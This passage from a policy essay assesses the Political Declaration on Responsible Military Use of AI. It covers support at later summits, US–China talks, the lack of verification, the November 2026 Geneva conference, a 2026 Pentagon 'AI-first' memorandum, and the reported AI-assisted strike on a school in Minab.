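Support was lower at the next summit, in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending backed the outcome document when it came out in February 2026, as Digital Pakistan reported, and neither the United States nor China was among them. More governments joined later, and by mid-2026 the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45. The fairest comparison with Seoul is therefore 45 against more than 60, a smaller drop than the initial 35 suggests.

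The loss of American support is one likely cause. Waldersee reports another in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation is plausible because the A Coruña document calls for more detailed measures, such as audit trails and incident reporting. If she is right, fewer states will accept a voluntary text that calls for more, even though no one can enforce it.

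Of the 45 governments on the November 2023 list of endorsers, 34 stayed interested without American leadership and backed the A Coruña document. Slovakia and all three Baltic states were among the 11 that did not. Panama and Ukraine, which endorsed the Declaration later, also backed the A Coruña document, as did nine countries that are not among the Declaration's known endorsers, including Pakistan, Chile, Kenya, Norway and Switzerland. A text that did not come from the United States could evidently attract some countries that the Declaration had not. But China, Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are on neither list, so American authorship cannot be the whole reason they stayed out of the Declaration.

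A United Nations resolution on military AI drew much wider support than the declaration. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025. The United States, which had backed an earlier version in 2024, voted against it, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Of these five, the United States and Israel had endorsed the declaration. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

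According to Bruun and colleagues, the resolution only arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, open to all UN members and to companies, researchers and campaigners. But the United States said it risked leading towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and American forces. This greatly overstates what a three-day meeting could do, but the concern about where it might lead had some basis. The Secretary-General had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, and Just Security suggested the talks could lead to a formal working group.

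In 2025 the United States objected mainly to the UN's role and did not rule out voluntary rules agreed elsewhere. Two months later it declined to back the A Coruña document, even though the document was non-binding and came from outside the UN, where the administration had said it preferred to hold talks.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The administration did discuss AI directly with China. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that the leaders might discuss channels for communicating about military AI risks. After the visit, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, said the two countries had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). He added that the United States also wanted to keep its advantage.

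Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced two written commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, neither of which is specifically about military use. It also says that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but does not connect this with AI.

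The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the scope of the agreement inconsistently, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

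The broader version would rule out autonomous weapon systems, which American policy allows. The narrower version would still permit an autonomous drone to attack a single vehicle. Bessent also did not say what the human would have to do, so involvement could mean approving each target or approving a whole operation in advance.

China's written account was more general. Xi said the two countries should cooperate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua did not report an agreement about military decisions. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military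 understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

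## Legal force, verification and the record of compliance

The Declaration has no legal force, no verification and no penalties. An agreement can have any one of these without the others, and each would add something different, though critics often treat their absence as a single defect.

If the Declaration were legally binding, a state that broke it would violate international law. Other states could demand that it stop and make amends, and a new government would have to follow a withdrawal procedure before dropping the commitment. But making the Declaration binding would not reveal whether states were complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

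Verification would make violations easier to detect, and it doesn't require a treaty. The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for Europe and Central Asia, is not legally binding, yet it provides for inspections of troops and exercises. Penalties would then increase the consequences of getting caught. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. They could do so because the convention had a clear ban, an organisation able to investigate and a rule that allowed the suspension.

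The lack of verification is probably the most serious of the Declaration's three gaps. A legal duty to test military software would change little if nobody outside the defense ministry could find out whether the tests took place.

### The case against a voluntary text

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association argued on the day of the launch that the principles, however commendable, are not formal rules and so are not readily enforceable. Any state, including the United States, could therefore endorse them, claim to comply and "violate them with impunity". "With impunity" is a little too strong, because a government that breaks a public promise can face questions in its own parliament, and allies may hesitate to use its systems. But these consequences follow only if somebody discovers the breach, so Klare's argument depends on verification as much as on law.

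The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots thought the Declaration was harmful as well as weak. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), it said that autonomous weapons need a ban if people cannot meaningfully control them or if they target human beings, and that others need limits on matters such as where they operate, for how long and with how much force. The Declaration contains no such bans or limits. The campaign also saw the Declaration as resisting the growing momentum towards a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes a campaign official who called it an attempt to "radically undermine" that effort.

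The first premise is part of the old dispute over whether existing law is enough. The second is correct about bans, but the campaign overstates it by complaining that the text also neglects reliability and traceability, since the February version called for rigorous testing and auditable records.

Stop Killer Robots also called the Declaration a step back from the joint proposal that the United States had made in Geneva, which accepted that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. That criticism now looks weak. The State Department (2023) told Breaking Defense in March that the Declaration was independent of the Geneva talks and that the department would keep promoting the joint proposal there, and the draft articles of May 2023 did cover prohibited weapons. The claim that the Declaration displaced a treaty is harder to judge. The Geneva conference of November 2026 offers the best test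 of it so far.

### The case for it

Supporters first cite how quickly governments joined the Declaration. Dozens endorsed it within nine months, while the Geneva talks had produced no new agreement in nine years. This is partly because the Declaration's commitments were less demanding.

The Declaration's scope is a more substantial advantage. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms* (2024), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because armies can use it for almost anything. She argues that talks on autonomous weapons therefore address only a fraction of the problem. AI is often brittle, so a system can work perfectly in tests but fail in the field, and a rival might mistake the failure for a deliberate attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover a faulty intelligence tool that caused such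 a misunderstanding.

The Declaration could also spread good testing practice. Steene and Jenks explain that a well-defined use makes a system easier to test, and that a vaguely defined use makes unintended results more likely. Good testing benefits an army whatever its rivals do, since a malfunctioning drone endangers the army's own troops. States have this reason to follow much of the Declaration even if nobody checks, but it weakens when commanders believe that delay is more dangerous than a faulty system.

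Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that treaty negotiations may drift away from what armies are doing. They write that armed forces want to work out how to use AI safely, but that many are now deploying it under haphazard policies or none. Horowitz promoted the Declaration as a Pentagon official, so he has a stake in the argument. But he and Kahn concede that the REAIM summit texts, which are voluntary like the Declaration, are unenforceable. They want middle powers to take over helping other countries build expertise.

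These arguments do not answer the demand for bans. Depp welcomed the revised text but argued that agreement among countries that already think alike merely writes down an existing norm and does little to change behaviour. Kahn did not present the Declaration as sufficient either. She thought that confidence-building measures work by accumulating, and wanted governments to find a way to measure progress on the principles. A voluntary text on military AI in general could coexist with a treaty on autonomous weapons, provided that the text does not prevent the treaty.

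### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group, whose mandate was ending. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' count of states supporting a binding instrument had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

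Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposed mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. During Friday night the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and left its legal status open.

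Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thoni, described the main concession similarly. He said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the process to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

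This evidence only weakly supports the claim that the Declaration displaced a treaty. Russia, which never endorsed the Declaration, made the final objections and had a veto under the consensus rule. The United States opposed a binding text before it wrote the Declaration and still opposed one after letting the follow-up meetings lapse.

Other governments also sought new rules despite having endorsed the Declaration. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, five of the seven countries behind the proposal, had endorsed the Declaration. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. At least half of the governments that Bruun and colleagues list as supporting that statement had endorsed the Declaration.

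The Declaration may still have had a subtler effect by giving the United States a respectable alternative to offer when other governments asked for a treaty. The Geneva talks are also only one possible route to a treaty. If treaty supporters move to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and states that endorsed the Declaration then cite it as a reason to hold back, the campaign's claim will be much more plausible.

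The conference also weakened an American argument against negotiating a treaty. In 2023 the State Department said it was "not the right time" to negotiate because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. It urged them to clarify existing law first, which it said a treaty would require anyway. The experts spent the next three years drafting elements of an instrument, but the United States, under a different administration, still did not want binding rules at the end of that period.

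### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missiles and watch a factory, but most of the Declaration's measures concern what happens inside a defence ministry, such as who reviewed a project, what the tests covered and how well the staff understood the system, none of which is visible in a satellite photograph. Software is also easy to change after an inspection. An update could allow a drone that previously needed an operator's approval for each attack to attack without it, and the drone would look exactly the same.

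The text makes outside checks harder still, because audits stay inside each ministry and each government chooses what to publish.

In March 2023 the State Department publicly said that the United States had committed to all the practices and had published policies describing how it was implementing them, in contrast to the "opaque policies of Russia and China". The contrast was partly fair, because anyone can read the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, and see what reviews it requires.

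The directive is public, but that does not show that officials follow it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review process, or when. Little had changed three years later, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. The American public therefore cannot tell how often officials apply the directive, waive it or reject a weapon under it.

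Other endorsing states can publish their own policies, but the Declaration provides no common template for comparing them. Britain endorsed it in 2023, but three years later outside analysts urged the new government to invest in mandatory testing and in transparency about implementation (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*).

Confidence-building measures could disclose some information without exposing secrets. A ministry could publish how many systems senior officials reviewed each year and how many they sent back, without naming the systems. It could release its testing standards but keep the results classified, or let cleared officers from an allied country examine a sample of its records. It could also tell other governments promptly when an AI system malfunctioned near their forces. Bruun and colleagues report that the UN Secretary-General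 has encouraged states to consider such measures at the regional level.

These steps would not amount to verification, because a government could publish false numbers. But numbers are specific enough that a leak or a parliamentary inquiry can expose false ones, while a general assurance of responsible use is almost impossible to disprove.

Compliance was much easier to check under the Cold War agreements Kahn cites, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the non-binding Helsinki Final Act, which required states to announce major military manoeuvres in advance. A ship's crew can see another vessel cut across their bow, and large troop movements are hard to hide, so each side could tell when the other had broken its promise.

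### China's no-first-use pledge

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot verify this promise in advance either, because war plans are secret and a missile built for retaliation can also strike first. For decades China kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads separately from their missiles. This was consistent with the pledge but did not prove that China's leaders would keep it in a crisis.

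The difference lies in what happens when a government breaks its word. First use of a nuclear weapon would be unmistakable, and the attacker would struggle to hide its identity. If China attacked first, everyone would know it had broken its promise, though too late for the victims.

If an army skips a test or a legal review, nobody outside the ministry may ever learn of it. A system's accident record does not show whether a state kept its promise under the Declaration, because a poorly tested system can work for years without an accident and a well-tested one can still kill civilians. The measures are also less clear than the Chinese pledge, since a government can always argue that the care it took was "appropriate".

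### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Published policy can at least show which way a government is moving. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a strategy memorandum ordering its forces to become "AI-first". The memorandum lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute, and calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

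The memorandum also requires the department to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier could then no longer use its terms of service to forbid a lawful military application. The Declaration also requires military AI to comply with the law and has no rules about contracts, so the memorandum's requirement does not contradict it. But most of the Declaration's ten measures concern testing, training and oversight that the law may not require, and an army can neglect these if legality is the only limit. Just Security calls the "any lawful use" standard "relatively unspecific", and notes President Trump's remark that he does not "need international law".

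The measures on testing and defined uses fit the strategy least well. Measure I calls for testing throughout a system's life, so the department would need to retest any targeting tool that received a new underlying model, and thirty days is a short time to do that. Measure H calls for well-defined uses, while the department plans under the strategy to give general-purpose models to all three million of its personnel.

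Still, the memorandum does not prove a breach. It does not abolish testing, and it calls for simulation, continuous field experiments and criteria for making them robust. The board might waive only pointless paperwork, but outsiders cannot check this without a public record of what it waives.

Directive 3000.09 is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement over the use of force.

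The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite. The update matters for the Declaration because the directive's senior reviews were a model for measure C. The Pentagon could weaken those reviews without breaking any formal commitment to the other endorsing states.

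### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system built by the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

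Cole and Wilkinson likewise write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target from old data and that human oversight failed to catch the mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, a pace that raises the question of automation bias. The average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams work at once and staff may prepare targets well before a war.

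The reported causes point to different measures, and most of the relevant records are in the Pentagon's hands:

| Possible cause | Measures concerned | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence about the site | Appropriate care (E); safeguards against unintended consequences (J) | The target file and the dates of its images |
| Staff trusted a recommendation too readily | Training and automation bias (G) | Training records and logs of how staff checked the target |
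| Commanders ignored warnings | Appropriate care (E); lawful use (B) | Messages and orders from before the strike |
| The software performed badly, which Palantir disputes | Defined uses (H); testing (I) | Test reports and the system's output |

If the cause was old intelligence, the measure on auditable records (F) would not help much, because it does not cover the files that analysts feed into a system during a war. If commanders ignored warnings, AI may have contributed only a little.

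Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in it, though he said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

Releasing all the records might not settle the matter either. Even if the logs showed that an analyst approved the target in twenty seconds, the Pentagon could still reply that its staff had completed the required course.

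The strike has received some outside scrutiny under binding law. Cole and Wilkinson report that the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was a potential war crime. However, no outside body has a mandate to judge whether the United States followed the Declaration.

Human rights organisations accuse Israel, another endorsing state, of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, partly through the reported use of an AI-assisted targeting system called Lavender. Israel denies the allegations. Some of the reported use came before Israel endorsed the Declaration. To assess its compliance since then, outsiders would need the same kinds of internal records that they lack for Minab.
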